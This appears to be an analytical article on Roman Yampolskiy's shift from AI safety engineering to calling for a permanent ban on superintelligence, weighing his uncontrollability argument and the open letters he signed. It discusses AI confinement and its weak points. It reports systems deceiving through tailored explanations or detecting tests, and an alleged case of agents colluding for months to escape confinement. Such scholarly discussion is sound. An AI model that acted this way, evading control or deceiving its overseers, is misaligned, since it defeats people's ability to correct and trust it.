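# Roman Yampolskiy's calls to pause or stop the development of superintelligence

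## How Yampolskiy's position changed between 2011 and 2026

Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who argues that nobody should build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. He was born in Riga in 1979 and received his doctorate from the University at Buffalo in 2008. His thesis used behavioural biometrics, which identifies users by how they act, to detect people using a computer system without permission. He joined Louisville the same year and founded its Cybersecurity Lab. In a 2026 interview on the talk show Triggernometry, he traced his concern about AI to his doctoral work, which dealt with online casinos. Bots had begun to play poker there, and as they improved, detection methods did not always keep up. Many writers credit him with coining the term "AI safety" in a 2011 publication.

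His writing since then uses a few other terms throughout. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of cognitive tasks at about human level or above. Narrow AI handles one kind of task, such as driving or drug design, however well it does that task. The control problem is how humans can stay safely in charge of an AI more intelligent than they are. It becomes pressing because an AI could go from human level to far beyond it through recursive self-improvement, in which it repeatedly redesigns itself or its successors to be more capable.

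In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2024 *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy defined AGI as a system that can perform in any domain a human can, and superintelligence as one superior to all humans in all domains. He added that people had lately begun to say "AGI" when they meant superintelligence. This change in usage matters when comparing his early papers, which propose limits on AGI research, with his recent interviews, which are mostly about "general superintelligence".

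### Safety as an engineering problem

Around 2011, academics usually discussed worries about how future machines would behave under the name "machine ethics". Yampolskiy thought the field spent its time arguing over which moral code to install. In his 2011 paper *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, he rejected the attempt to let machines make ethical decisions and proposed a new science of safety engineering instead. He also challenged his colleagues to build intelligent systems that can prove they are safe, even under recursive self-improvement.

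He then expanded the paper for the philosophy journal *Topoi* with Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox argue that humans mostly behave well because they fear punishment and gain from cooperation. An AI far more powerful than any state would have neither reason to behave well, and if it were smarter than its makers, it could get around any rule they imposed. Its intelligence would not guarantee good will either, because goals that favour human welfare are a tiny part of all possible goals. A superintelligence with some other goal would use up the matter and energy that people need to live.

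One defence was confinement, which means running the AI on sealed hardware. Yampolskiy treated this as a problem in computer security, his home field. He defined the task as restricting an AI to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless the people in charge authorise it. One variant of his protocol permits only "safe questions", where the possible answers exist beforehand and a human could check the reply unaided. For example, a scientist with two candidate cures for cancer, each needing three years of work, could ask the AI which to try first. A bad pick would waste three years, but neither cure could be a ruse by the AI to escape, because the scientist devised both. The reply takes a single bit per cure, which leaves little room for a hidden message.

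Yampolskiy and Fox acknowledged weaknesses in confining an AI. A superhuman mind might persuade its human gatekeeper to let it out, and even the tiny electrical currents in its hardware are a form of contact with the outside world. They called any such scheme a stopgap that might be useful until superhuman intelligence arrives.

Their long-term goal was much harder: a safety mechanism that would still work after thousands of generations of self-improvement without human intervention. They called this the grand challenge of the field. They reasoned that a superintelligence could probably outwit every constraint, so the mechanism had to lie in the AI's goals. Ideally, each generation would also prove, in a way outsiders could check, that it and its planned upgrades were safe.

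They gave several reasons to doubt that anyone could do this. Errors multiply as a system grows more complex, and a single bug would void the guarantee. They also cited Löb's theorem, which they took to show that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An AI that reasons within such a system has trouble certifying a successor that reasons the same way, because it would have to certify its own proofs. But they thought the AI itself could be a powerful ally, since a system that pursues a goal has a reason to preserve that goal through every upgrade. They illustrated this with an example from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill.

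In this early work, Yampolskiy and Fox already did not believe that external constraints could contain a superintelligence. They relied entirely on giving it the right goals before it grew more capable. If that worked, they expected humanity to benefit from an immensely powerful tool.

### Review boards and bans

In the same article, Yampolskiy and Fox called for limits on research. They accepted narrow AI, such as mail sorters and spell checkers, because it poses no existential threat, but they called AGI research "without careful safety design in advance" unethical. Their main reason was that AGIs could outcompete humans for basic resources and so drive them extinct. They also argued that an AGI modelled on the human mind might be able to suffer, which would make many experiments on it wrong in themselves.

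The remedy, borrowed from medicine, was to have panels of AI experts with training in ethics read each research proposal and decide whether it was narrow or might lead to full AGI. Proposals that might lead to AGI would face measures "ranging from supervision, to funding limits, to a partial or complete ban", while work on AGI safety would be encouraged as long as its risks stayed in proportion. The two precedents cited were the institutional review boards that have overseen university research since the 1970s and the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, where biologists drew up containment rules and ruled out some experiments altogether, such as cloning pathogens. In both cases scientists largely complied without much formal enforcement. The model suits academic AGI research better than research at a company that needs no grant and submits no proposal.

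Yampolskiy (2013) repeated the proposal more bluntly, and under his name alone, in a May blog post titled *Is Artificial Superintelligence Research Ethical?* His main claim, that AGI research "should be considered unethical", no longer included the qualification about prior safety design. He proposed that review boards cut off funding for work that might lead to uncontrolled AGI, or ban it completely or in part, with a possible exception for safety measures and control mechanisms. To illustrate the danger, he described a superintelligence that is ordered to make all people happy and might do so by drugging everyone or surgically fixing a smile on every face. He was still hopeful about research into solutions. After analysing dozens of proposals, he concluded that the search was only beginning, and he wanted even unlikely methods explored as long as they created no significant new danger.

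In *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2014), Yampolskiy and the researcher Kaj Sotala reviewed the proposals then in circulation. They considered regulation one of the more promising near-term measures, though they recognized that it would be hard to enforce worldwide. Their rejection of relinquishment, the outright abandonment of AGI, is the part of Yampolskiy's early work that is hardest to reconcile with what he asks for now. They argued that relinquishment had the difficulties of regulation in a worse form, and that humanity had never permanently given up a general, many-purpose technology.

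### The turn of 2020

Yampolskiy continued designing safeguards for the rest of the decade. In 2017 he co-wrote a paper on the race for AGI, and in 2018 he and Michaël Trazzi proposed building deliberate weaknesses into powerful AI, for instance by barring a system from reading or altering its own source code. In July 2020 he posted *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which draws on arguments and evidence from many disciplines to conclude that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. His claim that the control problem has no solution for superintelligence is known as the uncontrollability thesis. In the journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he wrote that researchers will never find a safe design for superintelligence because none exists.

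The change began before the 2022 text, which quotes a passage from a 2018 volume he had edited. That passage already calls every step towards a friendly AI impossible. It says that human values are inconsistent and keep changing, and that even if they were fixed, nobody could verify that a self-improving machine would keep enforcing them. This verification problem was the grand challenge of 2011, now considered impossible to solve. Yampolskiy gave an account consistent with these dates in September 2026, when he told the podcast The Great Simplification that it had taken him "almost a decade" to realise he would never control such machines, and that he did not know why it had not been obvious from the start.

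Yampolskiy's recommendations in 2020 were milder than those in his 2013 blog post. In *On Controllability of AI*, he wrote that "limited moratoriums" and "even partial bans on certain types of AI technology" "should be considered". He added that nothing should be off the table, which leaves room for stronger measures, but the passage mentions neither a complete ban nor a review board. The strongest language nearby is a quotation from another writer, who likens the possible creation of an ethically inadequate superintelligence to a bomb that could destroy the planet. Immediately afterwards, Yampolskiy asks for more effort and funding for safety research.

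Both recommendations appear almost word for word in the 2022 journal version. They appear again in *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, the publisher's announcement of his 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, and Courthouse News also reported moratoriums and bans among the book's suggestions. But the announcement opens with a stronger claim, that nobody should develop AI without proof that it can be controlled. In 2022 he had written that researchers should show the problem is solvable before trying to build controlled AI, to avoid wasting resources, and that the burden of proof lay with those who think it solvable. The publisher's paraphrase turns that burden of proof into a condition for developing AI.

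By then, his spoken statements went well beyond his printed recommendations. He had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, a halt that ends after a set time or on a stated condition. In the summer of 2024 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that with general superintelligence "The only way to win this game is not to play it." The book's policy passages were four years old when it came out, so they are a poor guide to what he thought in 2024.

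### Whether partial safety is worth paying for

In the 2020 and 2022 papers, Yampolskiy bases his plea for funding on an analogy with mathematics. Mathematicians kept working after proofs showed that some truths lie beyond any formal system, and he thought safety researchers should not give up because of his own results either. He wrote that AI might never be completely safe, but that people could make it safer "in proportion to our efforts". About a page earlier, he had written that the field is unlikely to reach its ultimate goal, a controlled superintelligence, so the two statements agree only if a partly safe AI is worth having.

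Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar of philosophy and neuroscience at the University of California, Santa Barbara, argued in a late 2023 Scientific American essay, *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, that work on "safer AI" gives cover to reckless developers, who can keep building in the belief that somebody will find the answer in time. Hunt considers it settled by the 2022 paper that any solution will be only probabilistic, and argues that a superintelligence would find and exploit the smallest gap. When Hunt raised this with Jan Leike, then head of safety at OpenAI, Leike replied that the real world contains no perfect solutions, only ones that are good enough or not good enough.

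Yampolskiy did not accept Hunt's conclusion either. By Hunt's account, he thought that safety work might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1 percent to perhaps 2, and that this could be better than nothing. Hunt suggested that one in a trillion rising to two in a trillion was more accurate. "So you're telling me there's a chance," Yampolskiy answered. These figures come from a friendly argument and shouldn't be relied on, but the exchange shows Yampolskiy defending safety research against a reader who had taken his paper literally. It also shows an inconsistency in his position. If no safe design can exist, the chance of finding one is zero, unless the 1 or 2 percent is the chance that the paper is wrong.

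By 2026 Yampolskiy no longer wavered, and he had lost most of his goodwill toward people working on AI safety. In April he told Triggernometry that safety research continues but its progress has stopped at filtering words and topics, and that more money or time would make no difference. He said anyone who promises to solve the problem for a million dollars is "lying to you". In September he told The Great Simplification that lay people show more common sense about the problem than experts, who tend to ask for another grant, and that some people "get paid really well" to keep working on it. When asked about his well-known estimate of a 99 percent chance of extinction, he compared controlled superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, which he said anybody would give zero odds.

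This position is far from a request for more funding, which his publisher was still making on his behalf in 2024. But in 2026 he is arguing against the promise of a complete solution, which he had already ruled out in print years earlier. He also sees some value in partial measures. In the September interview, he said that confinement makes a system safer without making it safe, and that it "buys you time". He now thinks that time is less useful, though. Developers used to test a system and then decide whether to release it, whereas a sufficiently capable one may be able to escape during the tests. His own research now focuses on further impossibility proofs, meant for those who remain unconvinced.

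### From restriction to prohibition

It is largely accurate to say that Yampolskiy lost his belief in AI safety over these fifteen years but was always ready to restrict research. At the outset, he wanted review boards to have powers that included a complete ban, and he put this more firmly than anything he recommended in 2020, so his demands did not simply increase as he lost hope. He has also drawn the line between permitted and restricted AI in the same place throughout. His early papers put mail sorting and spellchecking on the permitted side. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, he suggests looking into collections of powerful narrow AIs as a substitute for one all-powerful system, and in The Great Simplification, his model of good AI is one that only folds proteins.

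But the early ban was proposed in the hope of eventually building a safe superintelligence. It was the top level of a scale that experts would apply project by project, and good safety work could earn a project permission. Once Yampolskiy held that no safety work could succeed, no project could earn permission, and his position amounted to a ban on developing superintelligence with no condition for lifting it. He was slow to say this in public, but he was explicit by September 2026, when he told The Great Simplification, "A pause is not enough. It has to be a permanent ban." That is very nearly the relinquishment he and Sotala had thought unworkable in 2014. When the host, Nate Hagens, asked whether humanity really could stop at simpler tools, Yampolskiy replied, "Not doing things is very easy."

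## The argument from uncontrollability to not building superintelligence

The uncontrollability thesis does not lead to a ban by itself. A ban also needs premises about how much safety is enough and about who has to prove what. Yampolskiy's 2020 paper, *On Controllability of AI*, and his later interviews supply them, and together they make an argument in five steps:

1. A less intelligent agent cannot control a more intelligent one indefinitely.
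2. Partial safety is not enough when the stake is human survival.
3. Anyone who claims that control is possible has to prove it.
4. Nobody has proved it.
5. So nobody should build superintelligence.

Even if it is uncertain whether a superintelligence can be controlled, the demand for proof still counts against building one. But Yampolskiy usually defends the stronger claim that control is impossible, and most of his evidence concerns that claim.

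### Whether a less intelligent agent can keep control

Yampolskiy concentrates on what he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that controlled it would also control anything weaker. But even if no method can control the worst case, some method may still control a weaker system, and he leaves weaker systems to future work.

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over where it is safe. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because it has decided that exercise would do them good.

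Yampolskiy argues that explicit, implicit, aligned and delegated control all fail to give people both safety and control. An AI under explicit control cannot carry out the order "Disobey!", since obeying it means disobeying. An AI under delegated control may look after people well, but it makes the decisions. Implicit and aligned control trade some safety for some control and guarantee neither. The "Disobey!" paradox is weak support for the argument, because no human employee could carry out that order either, and a machine that ignores it need not be dangerous. The point about delegation is sound but nearly true by definition, since handing over every decision means giving up control.

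His more practical reason is the gap in power between people and a superintelligence. He told The Great Simplification that societies have never produced a reliably safe human, but a group can restrain an individual because people are roughly equal in intelligence. A superintelligence would end that equality. He conceded on the Lex Fridman Podcast that it might be only five times smarter than people, not a million times, but he thinks any lasting advantage is enough to dominate in the long run.

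The 2020 paper supports this by describing limits on what people could know about such a system. Yampolskiy gives a short proof by contradiction that a person could not accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. If someone could, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. He adds that statistical predictions better than chance remain possible.

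Safety may need much less than exact prediction. People can predict that a strong chess program will make only legal moves, even though they can't foresee every move, because the program allows no others. It is harder to find a similar limit for an agent that acts in the world, where no rulebook lists the harmful moves. Yampolskiy gives the example of a tool that books flights. Its makers can check that it never picks a departure after the date the traveller needs to arrive. He sees no comparable check for a system that invents new physics.

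There is a similar limit on how well people can understand AI systems. The only complete explanation of a large neural network is the network itself, which is too big for anyone to understand, and any shorter explanation leaves things out. Yampolskiy compares a shorter explanation to a list of the top ten reasons why someone was fired. A summary that reliably covered the dangerous features would be enough for safety, but he thinks a capable system could tailor its explanations to deceive people.

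Yampolskiy told Fridman that more resources for verification can raise confidence in a system above 99.9 percent but never to 100, and that a system making a billion decisions a second for a century will eventually make an error. That is about 3 × 10^18 decisions, so even one error in a trillion would mean some three million errors. These would threaten human survival only if a single error could be fatal and nobody could correct it in time. Self-modification, the grand challenge of his early work, makes verification even harder because the system could store parts of its code elsewhere.

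People could use another AI to check a superintelligence. Yampolskiy replies that a controller must be at least as smart as the system it controls, so people would first need a controlled super-superintelligence, and so on without end. But checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A person with a pencil can multiply two large primes to confirm a factorisation they could never have found. The regress stops wherever a checker is simple enough for people to verify themselves. Yampolskiy accepts such checks for small, deterministic programs, so the disagreement is about whether they could cover a superintelligence's actions in the world.

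He also argues that the failures of general AI, unlike those of narrow AI, are unbounded. A narrow system has a finite set of choices, so its makers could in theory guard against every bad one. A general system has infinitely many choices, and each safety patch can open a new weakness. Defenders have to cover every weakness because an attacker needs only one.

This is a good argument against relying on tests and patches, but it does not rule out proof. A short proof by induction can show that a sorting program works on all of the infinitely many possible lists. General AI is hard to verify mainly because nobody can state precisely which of its possible actions count as harmful.

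Yampolskiy reads recent misbehaviour by AI systems as confirmation. On The Great Simplification in September 2026, he discussed an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said that thousands of agents worked together for four months to get around restrictions and break out of confinement, and that people took months to notice. If so, current safeguards can fail unnoticed for months against systems well short of superintelligence, which makes the same methods harder to trust with something smarter. The incident does not show that every possible safeguard would fail, and people did eventually detect the breakout.

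### Theorems about arbitrary programs

In his paper, Yampolskiy quotes an objection the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made years earlier. Yudkowsky argued that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone will ever think of, and "It only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier." He also said that "impossible" can mean either that something has been mathematically proven impossible from stated axioms or that "I can't see any way to do that."

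Yampolskiy says he is aiming for the mathematical kind. However, his proofs concern exact prediction and paradoxical orders, and much of the remaining case is a survey of impossibility results from fields such as control theory, economics and physics. He argues that controlling AI would require solving several of these unsolvable problems. That holds only if control requires solving each of them in its general form. Near the end, he quotes the computer scientist Richard Lipton, who warns that impossibility proofs are often imprecise about which methods they cover and says researchers should respond by looking at the methods left out.

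Rice's theorem, from computer science, is the clearest case. It applies to any property of a program's behavior that some programs have and others lack, such as never producing a harmful output. No algorithm can examine an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it has such a property. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then causes harm if the checker classifies it as safe and behaves well if the checker classifies it as harmful, so the checker would be wrong either way.

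But a theorem about arbitrary programs doesn't rule out proofs about particular ones. A person can see without a universal checker that a program that prints one word and stops will never do anything else. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom Yampolskiy quotes, argues that people can design a machine with the properties they want, rather than having to work out how to control one that arrived from outer space.

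Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) make this reply in detail in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They propose starting with a finite set of components that engineers have proved safe, and combining them only through operations that preserve safety. This produces an infinite family of systems that are all safe by construction.

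They also describe a simpler design, in which a judge program checks every output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. This works for any model that always halts, meaning it finishes its computation. Otherwise, the judge might wait forever for an output.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge a large gap in their reply, which assumes that somebody has already written a judge that captures human values correctly. For a superintelligence, the judge would have to recognise harm in plans that no human understands, which raises Yampolskiy's worry about prediction again. Their earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), adds that agents can break the guarantee. A language model may finish every answer, yet an agent that calls it in a loop may run forever, and a judge of single answers has not assessed the whole sequence.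 Melo and colleagues suggest forcing the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps, but stress that halting makes alignment checkable without ensuring it.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, answers that such guarantees do not last when a system rewrites itself. An exhaustive search can in principle certify one fixed, finite system, though it may take impossibly long. But whether a program's successor will be safe whenever the program is safe, and unsafe whenever the program is unsafe, is a question about what the program does. Rice's theorem therefore applies again, and no general algorithm can answer that question before the change. Gumbau Mezquita adds that a second AI cannot solve this problem, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI in need of auditing.

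This result narrows the reply but does not defeat it. The proof assumes an update rule that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Engineers could look for a rule that never does so, such as one that accepts successors only from a family they have already proved safe, and the theorem would not apply to it. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as sacrificing generality, but neither side has proved whether a system under them could still be a superintelligence. Gumbau Mezquita also concedes that the result does not show that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

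In 2020, Yampolskiy answered Russell by accepting his argument in theory but disputing that it would hold in practice. He noted that a leading machine learning conference drew over 10,000 people, while a safety workshop there might draw 100. From this he inferred that safety-minded researchers had about a 1 percent chance of building the first AGI. Assuming they were ten times as productive as their colleagues raised the chance to about 9 percent, which left a 91 percent chance of an arbitrary system not designed to be safe.

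Conference attendance is a poor guide to who will build the first AGI. More importantly, the calculation is about what developers are likely to do, so it would support a law requiring them to build checkable systems at least as well as it supports the claim that no such system can exist.

He gave a better answer in 2024, when Lex Fridman asked him about AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that people design AI and therefore control its risks. Yampolskiy said this was true of older systems made of explicit rules. Today's developers, he said, supply data and computing power, let the model grow like an alien plant, and then test it to find out what it can do. This is very different from building a system out of proven parts. But the objection applies to current methods, and in the same interview he allowed that some alternative to neural networks might avoid the problems he describes, although he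 could not see how. That is hard to reconcile with his 2020 conclusion that no safe design for superintelligence exists.

### From no guarantee to near-certain catastrophe

Yampolskiy rejects partial safety because extinction allows no second attempt. After an ordinary security breach, the victim can get a new password or credit card, but nobody can replace humanity. He therefore wants systems that are 100 percent safe indefinitely. This explains why small risks matter so much, but it does not show that the risk is large. A system without a guarantee of safety might have a one in a million chance of killing everyone or be almost certain to do it.

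*On Controllability of AI* claims that no safe design exists, but it also draws a weaker conclusion, that advanced systems can never be *fully* controllable, which is compatible with a very small risk. Yampolskiy also writes that loss of control "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk". Babies, for example, do not control their parents but are much better off with them than without. He objects to a future in which people depend on AI in this way because they would give up their freedom. This is a serious objection, but it is separate from the risk of extinction.

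Loss of control does not by itself imply extinction, so Yampolskiy also needs a premise about what the AI would do. He had argued early on that safe goals are rare, and in the paper he adds that the first AGI will in effect be a random draw from the designs that are easiest to build. Training is not a random draw, though, because developers select models that behave well in tests. Yampolskiy answers that good behaviour in tests may not last. A system may detect that it is being tested, or its aims may change later as it learns, much as people sometimes abandon the religion they grew up in.

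The Lex Fridman Podcast is a weak source for the 2024 estimate, which many people credit to Yampolskiy, that AI has a 99.9 percent chance of destroying humanity within a hundred years. Fridman introduced him as someone who puts the risk at "99.99 and many more nines percent" and suggested the hundred-year period. Yampolskiy did not give a number in reply. When he later mentioned 99.9, he was talking about how reliable verification could become.

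Yampolskiy gave reasons for expecting the worst. He argued that developers would have to write the most complex software ever made, get it right on the first try, and keep it free of bugs for a century or more while it learned, modified itself and dealt with malicious people. Fridman objected that unintended behaviour is a long way from killing billions. Yampolskiy replied that the damage grows with the system's capability. Greater capability does make the worst possible failure much worse, but it doesn't follow that every failure would be that severe.

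Yampolskiy's figure of 99 percent expresses how sure he is of his thesis and is not a calculated forecast. He told The Great Simplification that it "just represents the impossibility" of a controlled superintelligence, and the nines do not correspond to any property of a model. After control is lost, he said, it is a matter of time before the system decides to do something with people.

The risk of extinction over a century depends heavily on whether the danger persists. With a constant yearly risk r, the chance of surviving a century is (1 − r)^100. The yearly rates used here are illustrative and are not Yampolskiy's. A constant risk of 1 percent a year leaves about a 37 percent chance of survival, while a 99.9 percent risk over the century requires a yearly risk of about 6.7 percent. But if the risk starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total risk stays at or below about 2 percent,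 however long people wait.

Any constant risk, however small, makes disaster nearly certain if it lasts long enough, which is why the word "indefinitely" matters so much in Yampolskiy's argument. Disaster would not be nearly certain if the risk fell fast enough, but he expects it to rise, because more computing power reliably produces more capable systems, while ten times the money does not produce ten times the safety. He also thinks a superintelligence might wait for years while it gathered resources, so a decade without trouble would be weak evidence that the risk had fallen. These points give reason to doubt that the risk will fall fast enough, but they do not establish a yearly rate anywhere near 6.7 percent.

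### Who has to prove what

Even a 2 percent chance of extinction would be enormous by the standards of any other product, so the burden-of-proof argument does not require anyone to know the odds. This makes it more persuasive than Yampolskiy's forecast of near-certain extinction. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he pointed out that makers of cars and drugs have to show that their products are safe, whereas AI companies expect critics to explain exactly how a system would kill everyone. He also argued that building superintelligence would be an experiment on eight billion people, who could not give informed consent because nobody understands what they would be consenting to.

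The comparison supports putting the burden of proof on developers, but not the level of proof Yampolskiy asks for. Regulators approve drugs that harm some patients when the benefits are large enough, and no car would pass a test that demanded zero failures forever. Yampolskiy can reply that a bad drug can be withdrawn, whereas extinction is irreversible. That justifies a far stricter standard than for drugs, but it does not show that the standard must be absolute certainty, which he believes nobody can reach even for ordinary software.

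The burden of proof also determines only what people should do while they don't know whether superintelligence can be controlled. Yampolskiy sometimes treats the lack of proof that it can be controlled as evidence that it can't. His own paper gives a good reason to be cautious about this inference, quoting the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that early failures to solve a problem are little evidence of its difficulty unless they produce a proof of impossibility.

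The claim that nobody has proved control possible holds up well. In September 2026 Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that he knew of no patent, paper or prototype for a mechanism that could scale to superintelligence. Melo and colleagues do not offer one, because their method starts from a judge that nobody knows how to write. The optimists quoted in *On Controllability of AI* mostly offer opinions and probabilities. Tobias Baumann, for example, puts the chance of successful alignment at 80 to 90 percent, which leaves a 10 to 20 percent chance of failure. Someone who accepts those odds could reject nearly everything Yampolskiy says about impossibility and still agree that nobody should build superintelligence yet.

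That agreement covers only a temporary prohibition, as the word "yet" indicates. The high stakes and the lack of proof that superintelligence can be controlled justify prohibiting it until someone supplies that proof. A permanent prohibition requires the argument's first step in its strongest form, that no design could ever make superintelligence controllable, and Yampolskiy has not proved that.

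## What Yampolskiy asks for and which statements have his support

Yampolskiy's name appears on two public statements about advanced AI, both from 2023. One called for a pause of at least six months, and the other did not call for a halt. A third statement, from 2025, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, but there is no confirmation that he signed it. In interviews, he has called for more than any of the three statements do.

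### The two statements of 2023

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), the signatories' central demand was that all AI labs immediately stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly.

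The demand covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, so labs could keep selling GPT-4 and building weaker systems. There was no agreed measure of "more powerful", so the institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected that the letter missed most of the technical nuance about where to pause.

The demand also set a minimum length for the pause but no condition for ending it. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* ends with a passage about enjoying "a long AI summer" and a warning against rushing ahead unprepared. The signatories objected to the speed of development and the lack of preparation, so someone who expected safe superintelligence eventually could sign without contradiction.

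Biographical accounts list Yampolskiy among the letter's signatories, along with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. More than 30,000 people signed, but the pause never happened. A year later the institute noted that companies had instead invested vast sums in infrastructure for training even larger systems. OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025. Some commentators credited the letter with making governments treat AI as more urgent. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that it should have asked for an indefinite pause. Yampolskiy's later position is much closer to Yudkowsky's than to the letter's.

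The second statement is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A copy of the page archived on 31 May 2023 lists Yampolskiy among the AI scientists who signed.

This statement doesn't call for a pause or a limit on any kind of system. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it while their companies were building more capable models. It is good evidence that many prominent researchers agree with Yampolskiy that the risk deserves attention, but it doesn't show how many of them share his remedy. He blurred this difference in a July 2024 interview published by his university (UofL News, *Q&A*, 2024). Asked whether other experts agreed that action was needed, he cited the statement and said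 that top scientists were "agreeing with our message".

### The statements of 2025 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can proceed safely and stay in control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement sets no date and does not restrict today's models.

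The scope of the institute's prohibition depends on how superintelligence is defined. The institute defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Yampolskiy's definition requires superiority in all domains, so the prohibition could cover a system that he would not yet call superintelligent.

Supporters disagree on whether to call this a ban. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (October 2025) used the word in its headline. Russell, who signed, told the institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and that it simply required adequate safety measures. Either description could be right, depending on whether anyone can meet the safety condition. If Yampolskiy's uncontrollability thesis is correct, no one can, and Russell's safety requirement would stop superintelligence permanently.

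The Future of Life Institute has since counted more than 134,000 signatures. Its announcement names only about two dozen supporters. Yampolskiy is not among them, but this is weak evidence about whether he signed, so his signature remains unconfirmed.

The Future of Life Institute hosts a profile of Yampolskiy among those of researchers who work on existential safety. In the undated profile, *Roman Yampolskiy*, he writes that a superintelligence aligned with human values "would be the greatest invention ever made". The profile shows that he and the institute share a concern, but it does not count as a signature. Its hopeful tone fits his earlier work better than his recent interviews.

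The Pro-Human AI Declaration followed in March 2026. According to the institute's summary, a broad coalition demands that AI strengthen people and communities. The coalition objects to companies replacing humans in more and more roles and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. These concerns are much wider than superintelligence, and the summary does not name any class of system to halt or any condition for resuming work. There is no confirmation that Yampolskiy signed or endorsed the declaration.

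### Campaigners and other allies

Yampolskiy's support for PauseAI and Stop AI, two activist groups that campaign for a halt, is also unconfirmed. Their aims overlap with his, but that does not mean he backs either group or its methods.

In September 2026, Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that he saw a positive sign in a letter from perhaps 1,200 workers at leading AI labs, who were asking the government to build the infrastructure that would let them slow down. He also welcomed suggestions from lab leaders that they might be open to pausing.

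He was more guarded about Americans who oppose new data centres, many of whom worry about electricity prices and water. He called them "directionally aligned" with his side and was happy with what they were doing, but he wasn't sure their reasons were correct. He also doubted they could achieve a stop, because plenty of other places would welcome the jobs and infrastructure. He judges such campaigns mainly by whether they slow development, so his approval does not imply that he supports their other goals.

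In 2024, Yampolskiy told UofL News that people could vote for politicians who understand the issue, refuse to pay for AI subscriptions and avoid giving companies free training data. He also encouraged "pointless government red tape", which he would normally oppose, because it moves money from a company's computing budget to its legal budget. In the same interview, he said that students and teachers who don't embrace existing generative AI will become obsolete. Embracing AI is hard to combine with his advice on subscriptions and training data, since even someone who uses only free tools may be supplying that data.

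### Yampolskiy's own condition

On his podcast in 2024, Lex Fridman asked Yampolskiy whether he favoured pausing AI development for six months or completely. Yampolskiy rejected the choice and said, "The condition would be not time, but capabilities." Developers would stop until they could do certain things, and could then continue. This demand differed from the letter he had signed a year earlier, which defined the pause only by a number of months.

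He stated the condition most clearly to UofL News, saying that nobody should develop general superintelligence until a company or scientist can prove that it has "a safety mechanism that can scale to any level of intelligence". This is very strict, because a method that worked perfectly, but only for AI up to twice as capable as people, would fail the test. His reason is that a system that improves itself could pass the level at which the method stops working. A weaker mechanism would be enough only if developers could also prove that the system would stay below that level.

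Fridman asked whether anyone could write the required capabilities down, and Yampolskiy described a toolbox:

- a complete explanation of the system's design and workings
- predictions of its final goals and of every intermediate step
- some workable form of control, whether direct, shared or through an AI that acts as an ideal adviser
- verification
- communication without the ambiguity of human language

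This list is closer to a research programme than to a rule a regulator could apply. Yampolskiy did not say who would decide that a developer had all the tools. In his early proposals for review boards, he had at least given that job to a panel. The list may also include more than safety requires. If someone could prove that a system would never harm people, it is unclear why they would also need to predict every step it took.

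Working towards the condition could also be dangerous. Yampolskiy told Fridman that it is very hard to separate safety research from research that makes AI more capable. For example, if a neural network could turn its billions of numbers into readable code, people would understand it better, but the system could also redesign itself more easily. He still supported any work on safety, reasoning that nobody was slowing down anyway. That reason would no longer apply during a pause, and its supporters would have to decide which safety research to allow.

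### How a conditional pause becomes a permanent ban

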